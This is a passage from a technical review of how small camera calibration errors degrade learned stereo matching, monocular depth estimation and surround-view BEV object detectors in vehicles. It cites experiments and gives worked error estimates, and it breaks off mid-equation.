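Yang and colleagues compared their network with ELAS, a classical matcher from 2010, on 12 scenes from Middlebury, an indoor benchmark. Each scene has a perfectly calibrated version and an imperfectly calibrated one. On the imperfect versions, the network's average disparity error was 5.9% higher (4.1 pixels instead of 3.9), while the error of ELAS was 29.6% higher (10.8 pixels instead of 8.3).

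The team then rotated one image of each perfect pair about its centre to imitate roll, and separately shifted one image vertically to imitate pitch. A rotation of 0.05 degrees moved points at the image border by about one row and raised the network's error by 5.3%. A rotation of 0.4 degrees moved them by 8.6 rows and doubled the error to 8.0 pixels, still slightly below the error of ELAS on undisturbed pairs. A vertical shift of one pixel raised the error by only 1.0%, and a shift of 8 pixels raised it by 51.5%.

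Yang and colleagues give two reasons for this robustness. First, the network starts by matching coarse versions of the images, in which a misalignment covers fewer pixels. At an eighth of the original size, the example rig's 1.75-pixel shift is 0.2 pixels. Second, in half of the training samples, they moved one image vertically by up to 2 pixels and rotated it by up to 0.1 degrees. In a separate comparison, leaving out this step raised the average error from 4.01 to 4.28 pixels.

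More recent studies mostly test software that repairs the rectification, and score it by how well the rows line up. The usual measure is vertical flow, the average vertical distance between matching points in the two images. *Rectification-specific Supervision and Constrained Estimator for Online Stereo Rectification* (Gong, Yap and colleagues, 2025) improved on earlier methods by 10.7% on simulated drives and 21.3% on the recordings from the semi-truck. *Online Optimization of Stereo Calibration Accuracy* (2024) also measures calibration accuracy by the vertical offset between matched points.

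Yaw barely affects this score. In an image that extends 500 pixels from the centre in each direction, 0.1 degrees of yaw on the example rig causes an average vertical flow of 0.11 pixels, compared with 1.9 pixels for the same amount of pitch. A rectifier that removed all the pitch and roll but left the yaw would score almost perfectly, even though the object at 50 m would still appear at 43 m or 61 m.

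Peng, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Row Alignment* that aligned rows are necessary but not sufficient for good depth. Their main concern is that a rectifier can align a few matched points while cropping, stretching or unevenly scaling the rest of the image. On simulated drives, their method reduced vertical flow by 17% compared with the best earlier rectifier, but reduced the depth error of three learned matchers by 30 to 41%. During training, they check both the horizontal and vertical positions of a grid of points in the corrected images. This penalises yaw errors that vertical flow would mostly miss, and may explain part of the larger gain in depth. They still mainly use vertical flow to evaluate the real truck recordings, which have no dense set of known matches.

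### Robustness to misaligned rows and yaw bias

Robustness to misaligned rows is almost no evidence of robustness to yaw bias. When Yang and colleagues moved an image vertically, the correct disparity stayed nearly the same, so a good network could learn to ignore the disturbance. Yaw changes the disparity, so a network that measures it accurately will return the wrong distance, and better matching will not correct the error.

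Robustness to misaligned rows can make drift harder to notice. Cameras seldom turn about one axis only, so a knock that causes yaw will usually cause some pitch and roll too. With a classical matcher, the misaligned rows make the depth map sparser, which is a visible sign of drift. A network that tolerates a row or two of misalignment fills in the map, but the yaw error remains in every distance estimate.

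The closest test of pure yaw comes from research on 3D films. In *Disparity Has a Sign*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) rendered 4,275 frames from animated films and moved the image centres of the two virtual cameras sideways, which changed every disparity by the same number of pixels. They then ran six learned matchers on the frames. The matchers' average errors were between 2.2 and 4.0 pixels without the shift, and between 2.9 and 4.1 pixels when disparities increased by 16 pixels, as they would after an outward yaw of about 0.9 degrees on the example rig.

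Shi and colleagues measured these errors against the shifted disparities, which are the right answer for a film. A vehicle would convert the same outputs to distances with its old calibration, which doesn't account for the shift. By that standard, the matchers were wrong by about 16 pixels because they accurately matched the shifted images.

The result was very different when disparities decreased. After a decrease of 16 pixels, about 30% of pixels had negative disparities, and the networks' average errors ranged from 6 to 78 pixels. After a decrease of 32 pixels, average errors ranged from 13 to 150 pixels. The training data for these networks contain no negative disparities, and two of the six networks search only for disparities of zero or more. On the example rig, an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees makes disparities negative only beyond 286 m, so the effect would appear in distant scenery,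 while a car at 50 m would still have a clean but wrong disparity. Shi and colleagues also retrained the networks on shifted images, which kept average errors below 5 pixels across all the shifts. This fixes the problem for film, but in a vehicle it would remove one of the few visible signs of an inward turn.

A learned matcher could in principle resist yaw by using cues from a single image, such as the apparent size of a car. Xu and Xiang note that several recent matchers, including FoundationStereo, build in knowledge from single-camera depth networks. FoundationStereo was one of the six networks in the film test, where increasing the disparities by 16 pixels raised its error only from 2.15 to 2.91 pixels. The single-image cues evidently did not move its disparities far back towards their unshifted values.

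Driving might give a different result. Films change focal length from shot to shot, so the size of an object has no fixed relation to its disparity. A network trained on images taken by one model of car could learn that the road 30 rows below the horizon has a disparity of 10 pixels, and could shift its estimate towards that value when matching the two images gives a different one. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this.

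Such a test would not be difficult, because software can reproduce a pure camera rotation exactly, except at the edges of the image, by warping the pictures. Engineers could take recorded drives with lidar measurements of the true distances, turn the right-hand images by 0.1 degrees of yaw in each direction, convert the network's disparities to distances with the old calibration, and report the errors in metres. If the network relies on matching alone, objects at 50 m will appear at about 43 m or 61 m, depending on the direction of the turn. Values closer to 50 m would mean the network also uses what it has learned about the size and position of things on the road.

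## Single-camera depth networks when the camera tilts or the focal length is wrong

A single-camera depth network estimates distance from one image, but many distances can fit the same image, as with the two road signs in the pinhole example. For one camera of the example rig, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide at 50 m is 36 pixels wide in the image. A van 2.16 m wide at 60 m has the same image width, as would the car at 100 m if the focal length were 2,000 pixels. To distinguish these cases, the network needs assumptions about the object, the road and the camera, and calibration drift can make the assumptions about the camera false.

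### Apparent size and ground contact

Two cues are especially useful on a road. One is apparent size. If an object is H metres across and covers h pixels, its distance is

Z = fH/h

The network has to recognise the object and know how large such objects usually are. The other cue is the height in the image at which the object meets the road. If the camera is Y metres above a flat road and the contact point is y rows below the horizon, the distance is

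Z = fY/y

On the example rig, a car whose tyres touch the road 30 rows below the horizon is 50 m away. This cue works even for unfamiliar objects, but it depends on the camera's height and tilt.

Suppose the camera tilts up by a small angle ψ, and the network still counts rows from the old horizon. The image moves down by about fψ, which is 1.75 pixels for 0.1 degrees, and the car appears closer:

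Z′ = fY / (fY/Z + fψ) = Z / (1 + Zψ/Y)

If the camera tilts down, the plus signs become minus signs. A distance estimate of 50 m based only on ground contact becomes about 47 m or 53 m.

| True distance | Estimate after a 0.1° upward tilt | Estimate after a 0.1° downward tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.9 m | 10.1 m |
| 25 m | 24.3 m | 25.7 m |
| 50 m | 47 m | 53 m |
| 100 m | 90 m | 113 m |
| 200 m | 162 m | 261 m |

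The equation for tilt is the same as for yaw in a stereo pair, with the camera height in place of the baseline. In the example rig, the camera height is three times the baseline, so tilt causes roughly a third of the error that the same angle of yaw causes.

A small tilt barely changes apparent size, so the size cue still gives 50 m while the ground-contact cue gives 47 m. A wrong focal length affects both cues equally. In the stop-sign drive, the focal length rose from 1,810 to 1,935 pixels. That increases both h and y by 6.9%, so a network that assumes the old value would estimate that a car 50 m away is 46.8 m away, whichever cue it used. Comparing the cues could therefore reveal a tilt but not a change of focal length.

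### The MonoDepth experiments

The best-known evidence about which cue driving networks use to estimate depth comes from *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019), which studied MonoDepth, a 2017 network trained on KITTI. Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty stretches of road in other images, at simulated distances of one to three times the original.

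When both the size and the position of the car in the image changed with distance, as they would in a real photograph, MonoDepth's estimates followed the simulated distance. When only the position changed, the estimates were slightly too long and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

Tests with other objects also suggested that MonoDepth relies on where an object meets the ground. It often missed a fridge or dog pasted into the image and returned flat road in its place, but it detected both once they had a dark shadow underneath. It also detected a plain black triangle, at a distance that seemed to depend on the triangle's lowest point.

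The ground-contact cue requires the camera's tilt, which a network can either treat as fixed or estimate from the image. To find out which MonoDepth did, van Dijk and de Croon used the small tilts in KITTI as the car moves on its suspension. They extended the road surface in each predicted depth map to infinity to find the predicted horizon, and compared this with the true horizon from lidar. The predicted horizon moved only 0.60 times as far as the true one. They then imitated tilts of up to 2 or 3 degrees by cropping images at different heights, and the predicted horizon moved 0.71 times as far as the crop. The second figure is probably more reliable, because the shift was known exactly, whereas noise in the lidar horizon would lower the first figure.

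MonoDepth therefore corrected for part of the tilt, and the uncorrected part changed its estimates of the distance to obstacles. On the example rig, a network that corrects for 0.71 of a 0.1-degree tilt leaves a shift of 0.5 pixels, which changes a 50 m estimate to 49.2 m or 50.9 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. A correction of 0.60 leaves 0.7 pixels, which gives 48.9 m or 51.2 m. After a tilt of one degree, the size of the bracket error in the I-CAR notice, a correction of 0.71 still leaves 5 pixels, which gives 43 m or 60 m. Without any correction, the estimate would be 32 m or 120 m. These figures assume that the corrected share is the same for all tilts and cameras.

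van Dijk and de Croon pointed out that they had tested only one network trained on one dataset. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023), in *GenDepth*, found similar behaviour in a second network, which resembled MonoDepth's successor. They trained it in a driving simulator with one fixed camera and then changed the camera's parameters one at a time. Among other changes, they tilted it by 10 degrees, lowered it from 1.5 m to 1.2 m, and raised the vertical focal length from 570 to 750 pixels.

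After these changes, the network still found the shapes and edges of objects, but its estimated distances to the road and the objects on it became much less accurate. The ground-contact equation predicts distances 25% too long for the lower camera and 24% too short for the longer focal length. Koledić and colleagues report that the equation explained most of the loss of accuracy, but that some inconsistencies suggest the network also used other cues. Changing only the horizontal focal length, which makes objects wider but not taller, did not reduce accuracy. They also moved the image centre vertically by 40 pixels, equivalent to a tilt of about 4 degrees. A lens or sensor that shifts as it warms up can therefore cause the same error as a tilting camera.

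### KITTI's own calibration

Measuring the effect of a 0.1-degree tilt requires a dataset with camera angles accurate to at least 0.1 degrees, and KITTI's may not be. Van Dijk and de Croon measured the horizon in KITTI images moving up or down by as much as about 10 pixels as the car pitched on its suspension. That is roughly 0.7 to 1 degree by their pixel-to-degree conversion, so a single pitch value for the whole dataset is wrong by several tenths of a degree in many images.

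The recorded values may also be inaccurate. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, recalibrated the camera height and pitch for KITTI and four other driving datasets because the supplied information was missing or sometimes inaccurate. They do not say which datasets had inaccurate values, so KITTI's calibration is worth checking but may be correct. If the recorded pitch is off by 0.1 degrees, a network that uses it correctly can appear to be wrong by 3 m at 50 m.

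### Digital zoom as a test of focal length

Focal length is easier to test because researchers can compare two of a network's outputs for the same scene. In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to the original size. Apart from the loss of detail, enlarging a crop s times has the same effect as multiplying the focal length by s without moving the camera. The true distances stay the same, so the network's estimates should too.

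The researchers tested zooms of 1.25 to 3 times on 200 images from the KITTI dataset, 200 indoor images from NYUv2, and 400 indoor and outdoor images from DIODE. For each network, they fitted an exponent α so that a zoom of s multiplies the estimated distances by s^(−α). An α of 0 is correct. An α of 1 means that doubling the focal length halves every estimated distance.

The last column of the table shows the result of applying the KITTI exponents to the 6.9% rise in focal length from the stop-sign drive, assuming the network would otherwise have placed the object correctly at 50 m.

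| Network | Source of the focal length | α, all images | α, KITTI | Estimate for an object at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small | None | 0.95 | 1.28 | 45.9 m |
| Depth Anything V2, base | None | 0.85 | 1.19 | 46.2 m |
| ZoeDepth | None | 0.61 | 0.82 | 47.3 m |
| Depth Pro | Estimated from the image | 0.31 | 0.35 | 48.8 m |
| MoGe-2, small | Estimated from the image | 0.36 | 0.44 | 48.6 m |
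| UniDepthV2, small | Estimated from the image | 0.34 | 0.60 | 48.0 m |
| Metric3D v2, small | Supplied, correct | −0.07 | −0.03 | 50.1 m |
| Metric3D v2, small | Supplied, outdated | 0.93 | 0.97 | 46.9 m |

The last row is the closest to calibration drift. Metric3D v2 multiplies its output by the supplied focal length, so an outdated value makes the distances wrong by the same proportion. The table may exaggerate the errors of networks that estimate the focal length, because the smallest zoom in the test was 25%. Depth Pro's α across all images was 0.10 for zooms of up to 1.5 times and 0.32 for zooms of 2 times or more.

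Blurring the images without changing the field of view changed the predicted distances by at most about 4%, so loss of detail does not explain the results. Noor and Arifin also used photographs of 50 scenes taken with a real zoom lens. The small Depth Anything V2 had an α of 0.76 with both the lens and an equivalent digital zoom. Depth Pro's predicted distances stayed nearly constant in these scenes, which suggests that its error depends on the scene.

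The networks that estimate the focal length underestimate how much it changes. At 3× zoom, their estimates grew by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05. Noor and Arifin explain that a zoomed image is identical to an ordinary image of a scene squashed along the line of sight. At 2× zoom, a car 4.5 m long looks like a car 2.25 m long at half the distance. Both cars have the same width, so the network has to detect that the car is too short from front to back.

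This is weak evidence, and a network trained to minimise squared error responds to weak evidence by staying close to the average camera in its training data. In Noor and Arifin's simplified model, its estimate of the logarithm of the focal length is

μ + ρ(x − μ), where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the average over the training cameras, x is the value suggested by the image, τ² is the variance among training cameras, and σ² is the variance of the noise in x. If there is any noise, ρ is less than 1, so the estimate follows only part of a change. MonoDepth's partial correction for tilt may have a similar cause, although van Dijk and de Croon did not test this. When Noor and Arifin gave Depth Pro the true focal length, its α fell from 0.31 to −0.03.

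They attribute the errors of the networks without a focal length to reliance on apparent size. On road images, their test can't fully separate this cue from ground contact, because enlarging an image also moves the points where objects touch the ground away from the horizon by the same factor. The results therefore do not contradict the MonoDepth experiments. However, zooms centred on other parts of the image gave values of α of the same order, even though they move the horizon far from its usual row. This suggests that current networks do not simply measure the height of contact points from a fixed row.

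According to Noor and Arifin, AI agents wrote and ran the experiment code and drafted the text with limited step-by-step direction, and the two authors checked the results. They have published the code, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Errors of scale

A wrong focal length multiplies every distance by the same factor, which gives the scene the wrong scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, found that scale is also the main weakness of current networks when the calibration is correct. They ran 11 networks on 4,406 images from seven datasets, and tested seven of the networks with and without the true intrinsics. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

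The lowest failure rate for any network was 7.7%. In 78.8% of failures, the relative distances were largely right and only the scale was wrong. Multiplying each depth map by a single ideal factor, calculated from the true distances, would have corrected 98.3% of the failures.

A plausible explanation is that the networks misjudge the focal length. In *FoundationGeo*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the remaining error to focal lengths that are rare in training data. They found lower accuracy on four datasets with focal lengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,373 pixels, a range that their 10.2 million training images covered poorly. The example rig's focal length is at the lower end of that range.

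But many failures remained when Jiang and colleagues supplied the true focal length. On tabletop images where other networks had performed poorly, the networks DA3METRIC and UniK3D each failed 91% of the time, compared with 9% and 27% on the other tabletop images. A wrong focal-length estimate cannot explain these failures, because the networks did not have to estimate it. The test does not apply to FoundationGeo or the MoGe networks, which calculate scale without using the supplied intrinsics. It also does not show whether networks learn scale poorly at focal lengths that are rare in their training data, so *FoundationGeo* may still be partly right.

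Some of the difficulty came from the contents of the scene. When a robot arm filmed the same tables with and without objects, the average failure rate was 49% without objects and 30% with them. On KITTI, a driving dataset, no image made most of the networks fail, so the tabletop results may be a poor guide to performance on roads. But on DDAD, another driving dataset, at least one network failed on 62% of the images. On DDAD images where Depth Pro and at most one other network failed, Depth Pro typically placed objects at about 54% of their true distance. It would place a car that is 50 m away at 27 m, a much larger error than a tilt of 0.1 degrees would cause.

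An object of known size can correct a scale error throughout the image, but not the error from a tilt, because that error grows with distance. If the camera tilts up by 0.1 degrees, a distance estimated from the point where an object meets the ground is 1% too short at 10 m and 10% too short at 100 m.

### Supplying the calibration or inferring it

One remedy is to give the network the stored calibration. For each pixel, *GenDepth* calculates the distance at which the line of sight would meet a flat road and feeds these distances to the network. Koledić and colleagues argue against training networks to ignore ground contact, because apparent size helps little where there are no recognisable objects.

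*GVDepth*, by Koledić and colleagues, estimates one depth map from apparent size and another from ground contact. It averages them, giving more weight at each pixel to the map with the lower estimated uncertainty. Both maps depend on the stored focal length, but the ground-contact map also depends on the stored image centre, camera height and pitch. Koledić and colleagues describe the ground-contact cue as highly sensitive to calibration errors. If the stored pitch is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the size-based map might correctly place a car at 50 m while the ground-contact map places it at 47.2 m. With equal uncertainties, the network would return 48.6 m, which halves the error but removes the disagreement that could have revealed the tilt.

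Supplying correct intrinsics usually helps. It improved the average accuracy of all seven networks that Jiang and colleagues tested with and without them, and reduced the failure rate of the best one, MoGe-3, from 23.8% to 7.7%. In Noor and Arifin's tests, however, supplying the true focal length reduced Depth Pro's scale error on KITTI but increased it on DIODE. A network that takes the calibration as an input is fully exposed to drift in the stored values it uses.

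The other remedy is for the network to infer the camera's parameters from the image. Depth Pro, for example, has a separate part that predicts the focal length. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this lets it estimate metric depth without any information about the camera. An inferred value cannot go out of date, but it can be very inaccurate. Noor and Arifin also tested GeoCalib, a network that estimates only camera parameters. Its median error in focal length on ordinary images was a factor of 1.29, while the true focal length in the stop-sign drive changed by a factor of only 1.07. A stored value would therefore have to drift much further before a typical single-image estimate was more accurate. A vehicle could average the estimates over many images, but this would not remove the bias towards the cameras in the training data.

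Inference is more promising for tilt, because the road and the horizon are visible in many driving images. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) describes a network that estimates the orientation of the road surface from the image and needs only the camera height to convert its output to metres. Tilt therefore affects it less, but a change in camera height still rescales every distance. If a heavy load lowers the example rig's cameras from 1.5 m to 1.45 m and the stored height stays the same, a car 50 m away appears to be 51.7 m away.

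The evidence therefore favours giving the network the intrinsics and having it infer the tilt. Such a network would still be vulnerable to drift in focal length and camera height, and to any tilt it fails to correct. It is unclear how much of a 0.1-degree tilt would go uncorrected, because the deliberate tilts in these experiments were much larger, up to 2 or 3 degrees for MonoDepth and 10 degrees in the simulator.

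## Surround-view detectors given wrong camera positions

A car with surround view has cameras facing in all directions, and its BEV detector depends on the extrinsics of each one. Most research on these detectors uses nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each. The drives were recorded with six cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tests on nuScenes show that detection gets much worse when the extrinsics are wrong by several degrees, but they do not cover errors as small as 0.1 degrees.

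### Lifting pixels and projecting map cells

Lifting starts from the images. In Lift-Splat, an influential design from 2020, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, for each part of an image and estimates the probability of each of a series of depths. The software uses the intrinsics to find each part's line of sight and places a copy of the features at every depth along it, weighted by that depth's probability. It then uses the extrinsics to convert these points to vehicle coordinates and adds up the features that land in each map cell.

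With a camera from the example rig, an unnoticed yaw error of 0.1 degrees shifts the mapped position of a car 50 m away by 9 cm sideways, and a 3-degree error shifts it by 2.6 m. A pitch error has little direct effect because it mainly moves features up or down, and the map is seen from above. But it can still change the estimated depth if the network relies on where objects meet the ground, as MonoDepth did.

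Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, chose projection instead, because errors in the estimated depth carry over into a lifted map. BEVFormer starts from a grid of map cells and looks up the image features for each one. The software first converts a cell's grid position (x, y) to metres:

x′ = (x − W/2)s, y′ = (y − H/2)s

Here W and H are the numbers of cells across and along the map, and s is the width of a cell. The software then takes several points at fixed heights z′ above that location and finds the pixel (u, v) for each of them in camera i:

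λ(u, v, 1) = Tᵢ(x′, y′, z′, 1)

The matrix Tᵢ combines the stored intrinsics and extrinsics of camera i, and the network uses it to project points in a cell to pixels in that camera's image. Around each of these pixels, the network samples image features at a few learned offsets and adds them up with learned weights. If several cameras see the cell, the network averages their results.

When a camera moves, its Tᵢ is no longer correct, so the software fetches features from the wrong pixels. On the example rig, the road surface 50 m ahead should appear 30 rows below the horizon. If the camera tilts up by 0.1 degrees, the software still reads the same row, which now shows the road 53 m ahead. If it tilts up by 3 degrees, that row is above the horizon and may show only sky. If it tilts down by 3 degrees, the row shows the road 18 m ahead.

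A tilt of 0.1 degrees shifts the image by 1.75 pixels, but it does not necessarily misplace a car by 3 m, because the learned offsets may compensate for the shift and the points at other heights give the network more evidence. A tilt of 3 degrees shifts the image by 52 pixels, so the network samples around a point far from the right one. When two cameras see the same cell and only one has moved, BEVFormer averages features from the right place with features from the wrong one.

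### Tests with perturbed extrinsics

The most detailed recent test is in *NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026). NCGR is a version of BEVFormer with an added correction for wrong extrinsics. The team compared it with the original BEVFormer and with CAPE, a detector that describes positions relative to each camera to reduce its dependence on exact extrinsics.

The team changed the stored extrinsics and left the nuScenes images as they were. In the main test, every frame had new random errors of up to 15 degrees about each axis and up to 10 cm along each axis. The team repeated this for five fixed sets of cameras, ranging from the front camera alone to all cameras except the front one. In another version, the errors stayed the same throughout, with every component at its positive or negative maximum.

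The table shows the nuScenes detection score (NDS) in percent. Half of the score comes from mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. The other half depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes of the objects it finds.

| Extrinsics | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.8 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
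| Front camera wrong by up to 15°, changing | 46.2 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Five cameras wrong by up to 3°, changing | 47.2 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Five cameras wrong by up to 15°, changing | 28.0 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| Five cameras wrong by 3°, fixed | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Five cameras wrong by 15°, fixed | 24.1 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

NCGR did best when the errors were large. CAPE did best with correct extrinsics and with errors of 3 degrees, whichever set of cameras had the errors. The smallest error Pan and colleagues tested, 3 degrees, is 30 times the drift on the example rig.

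The fixed errors represent a bent camera bracket better than errors that change with every frame do. The fixed errors also lowered the scores more, at least partly because they were always at their maximum. Changing errors can make objects appear to move. With five cameras wrong by up to 15 degrees, CAPE's average velocity error was 0.73 m/s when the errors changed and 0.51 m/s when they were fixed, even though the fixed errors were larger.

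The benchmark's average position error can improve as calibration gets worse, because it includes only detections within 2 m of a real object. A car that the detector places more than 2 m from its true position counts as missed and drops out of the average. When the fixed error of the front camera grew from 3 to 15 degrees, BEVFormer's average position error fell from 0.75 m to 0.66 m, while its mAP fell from 36.4% to 27.5%.

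### The gated correction in NCGR

NCGR moves the projected points before BEVFormer samples the image. For each camera, a small network reduces the image features to one number between 0 and 1, called the gate. A second small network uses the gate and a map cell's features to predict how far to shift the cell's points in that camera's image, up to a tenth of the image's width or height. NCGR multiplies this shift by the gate, so a gate of 0 leaves the points where they were.

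During training, the detector builds each map twice, once with correct extrinsics and no shifts, and once with perturbed extrinsics and the shifts on. Training pushes the second map towards the first. At first, the software sets the gate from the true size of the simulated error. It then gradually switches to the network's own value, so the finished detector needs no information about the error.

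The gate cannot measure these simulated errors, because it depends only on the images and the errors change only the stored calibration. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gate as an operating point shaped by the training data. Another of their tests confirms that the gate stays open when the calibration is right. With correct extrinsics, halving the maximum shift after training lowered NDS from 52.0 to 50.0, and doubling it lowered NDS to 36.6. If the gate had closed, changing the maximum would have had no effect.

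The map cell's features are a better source of information because they combine several cameras, which may disagree. BEVFormer refines its map in six layers, and only the shifts from the last layer clearly moved the points closer to their correct positions. Those shifts reduced the average error across the five perturbed cameras by only 4.3%, from 254.6 to 243.8 pixels.

### Training with perturbed extrinsics as a defence

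Much of NCGR's robustness probably comes from its training. In the five-camera test with changing errors of up to 15 degrees, the trained detector scored 34.3 with the shifts switched off, still 6.3 points above BEVFormer, so more than half of the 11.7-point gain did not depend on the shifts. The other 5.4 points may overstate the shifts' benefit, because the network had learned to work with them even when the extrinsics were correct, and switching them off also disrupts what it learned.

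BEVFormer and CAPE had only their standard training. The comparison lacks a BEVFormer trained on the same perturbed extrinsics but without the added networks. Lift-Splat was already trained with perturbed extrinsics in 2020. Training this way needs no new data or hardware, and it seems to reduce accuracy little, since NCGR and BEVFormer scored almost the same with correct extrinsics.

However, Pan and colleagues drew the test errors from the same range as the training errors, and drew them separately for each camera. A heavy load that tilts the whole car moves all the cameras together, so their images stay consistent with one another and the network has no mismatch to learn from. The team also did not test wrong intrinsics or cameras that had physically moved. A detector can also tolerate wrong extrinsics without correcting for them. If one camera has turned by 1 degree, the detector may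 still find a car 50 m away but place it 0.9 m to the side.

Earlier studies used smaller errors. *CAPE* (2023) reports that at a rotation noise level of 4, presumably in degrees, mAP fell by 1.31% for a version of CAPE that also uses earlier frames, and by 2.39% for PETRv2, another camera-based detector. In *Multi-Camera Calibration Free BEV Representation for 3D Object Detection* (2022), perturbed extrinsics lowered NDS by 0.6 to 6.8% for BEVFormer and by 4.7 to 7.6% for PETR, the predecessor of PETRv2. The paper's detector does not use extrinsics, so its NDS did not change, although it scored slightly lower than the others when the extrinsics were accurate.

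That detector was certain to pass because the test changed only the listed camera positions, which the detector does not take as input. A fair test would rotate the images, because when a real camera turns, its images change while the network's weights still encode the camera positions from training.

### Detectors that also use lidar

Many research vehicles combine cameras with lidar, and their detectors seem to tolerate camera errors well. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) tested four such detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard with yaw errors in either the lidar or the cameras. Performance dropped sharply when the lidar was wrong but only minimally when the cameras were, even though a lidar error of +3 degrees and a camera error of −3 degrees produce the same misalignment between the two sensors. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no numbers in the text.

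Tahiraj and colleagues explain that lidar provides the main features for locating objects. The benchmark may also exaggerate the difference between the effects of rotating the lidar data and rotating a camera. Rotating the lidar data by 3 degrees shifts the measured position of everything around the car, so an object 50 m away appears 2.6 m to the side of its true position even if the detector works perfectly. Rotating a camera doesn't change the positions the lidar measures.

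This result need not hold for a vehicle that has only cameras, because its detector has no other sensor to locate objects. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, lost almost half its NDS when five of them had angle errors of up to 15 degrees. For vehicles with both cameras and lidar, a small loss may also mean that the detector made little use of the cameras. Camera errors could matter more where lidar returns few points, such as on distant objects, but an average over all objects would not show this.

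The result also affects how a vehicle should correct a misalignment. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that current recalibration software learns to adjust the lidar to match the camera, even if the camera moved. In that case, the adjustment makes the sensors agree again but makes the lidar positions wrong. Monitors that only compare the camera with the lidar also have difficulty telling which one moved. *FlowCalib* therefore checks the lidar alone, using the apparent motion of stationary objects. When the car drives straight ahead, a lidar that has turned to one side makes these objects seem to drift sideways.

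### Errors in published camera poses

Tests that perturb a dataset's extrinsics treat the original values as correct. In *SDGE*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that these values can be too inaccurate for stereo depth. They used nuScenes and DDAD, where images from neighbouring cameras overlap slightly at the edges. They rectified the overlapping regions with the published camera poses and ran a learned stereo matcher on them. In their DDAD example, the same object appeared on different rows in the two rectified images.

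The resulting depths had an average error of 88.5% of the true distance on DDAD and 94.0% on nuScenes. By comparison, 0.1 degrees of inward yaw causes an error of about 21% at 50 m on the example rig. Failed matches on misaligned rows probably added to the depth errors, so these errors do not measure how many degrees the poses were off.

Xu and colleagues then re-estimated the poses from seven frames of each drive. They solved for all six cameras together, requiring the relative poses to form a closed loop around the car. This reduced the average error to 14.2% on DDAD and 49.8% on nuScenes. Without this constraint, the errors were 47.4% and 77.9%, because the overlap between any two cameras is small.

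The team attributes the wrong poses to vibration during driving. Lens distortion is another possible cause, and it is usually strongest near the edges, where the images overlap. Timing could also contribute. If two cameras take their pictures 10 ms apart, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm in between.

These errors affect only some of the benchmark's ground truth. Lidar measures the true distances, so a wrong camera pose does not change a car's position in lidar coordinates. But researchers assign true depths to pixels by projecting the lidar points into the image using the stored poses. If a pose is wrong, a point on a car can land on a pixel showing the road behind it, and a depth network is then trained and scored on the wrong value. This matters most at the edges of objects, where neighbouring pixels can have very different depths.

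A BEV detector's ground truth, by contrast, can be right while its extrinsics are wrong. Its score with "correct" extrinsics then already includes some loss from miscalibration. This matters little when testing errors of 15 degrees, but a test of 0.1-degree errors would first need more accurate camera poses, as might the same test on KITTI.

Xu and colleagues also used the improved stereo depths as an input and an additional training target for BEVDepth, a detector that uses lifting. Its NDS rose from 60.0 to 61.9. This shows that better depth helps detection, but not how much the wrong poses had lowered the score, because the original BEVDepth had no stereo depths.

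### Confidence when the extrinsics are wrong

If a detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy, the vehicle could respond by slowing down or relying on other sensors. No published study appears to have measured both for a surround-view detector with wrong extrinsics. The tests above report mAP and NDS, which do not measure whether confidence fell. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its detections, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

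Judging from the geometry, a detector's confidence could stay high when one camera's extrinsics are wrong. A car's features move together, so the map may contain a complete car in the wrong place. Confidence is more likely to fall where a second camera covers the same cells and its features conflict with the first camera's.

The closest evidence comes from *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which grouped detections by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that matched real objects. For PETR, the average gap between the two grew from 8.6% on normal nuScenes data to 13.0% on corrupted data. But the 13.0% figure is an average over ten kinds of corruption of camera and lidar data, so it does not show the effect of wrong extrinsics.

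Correcting the confidence values afterwards with a standard method, fitted to normal data, reduced the gap to 3.0% on normal data but left it at 7.4% on corrupted data. Beemelmanns and colleagues added a measure of how closely the features behind each detection resemble those from training, but this lowered the gap on corrupted data only to 7.2%. The measure might detect features fetched from the wrong pixels but miss those of a complete car in the wrong place, which could still resemble features from training.

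Another approach is to give the detector an estimate of how uncertain the extrinsics are. *MLOD* (2020) does this for vehicles with several lidars, to make detection more robust to errors in the sensors' relative positions. The method needs a realistic estimate, which a vehicle does not have if a camera has moved unnoticed.

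## Whether a depth network's own uncertainty reveals drift

Many depth networks return an uncertainty with each distance, and a vehicle could slow down or rely on another sensor when the uncertainty rises. This helps against calibration drift only if the uncertainty also rises when the stored calibration goes out of date. The usual uncertainty estimates rise when an image is hard to interpret, a scene is unlike the training data, or a point has no clear match in the second camera, and a camera that has turned by 0.1 degrees may cause none of these.

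### Predicted variance

A network can have a second output that predicts how large its error is likely to be at each pixel. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, training minimises

L = (μ − D)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

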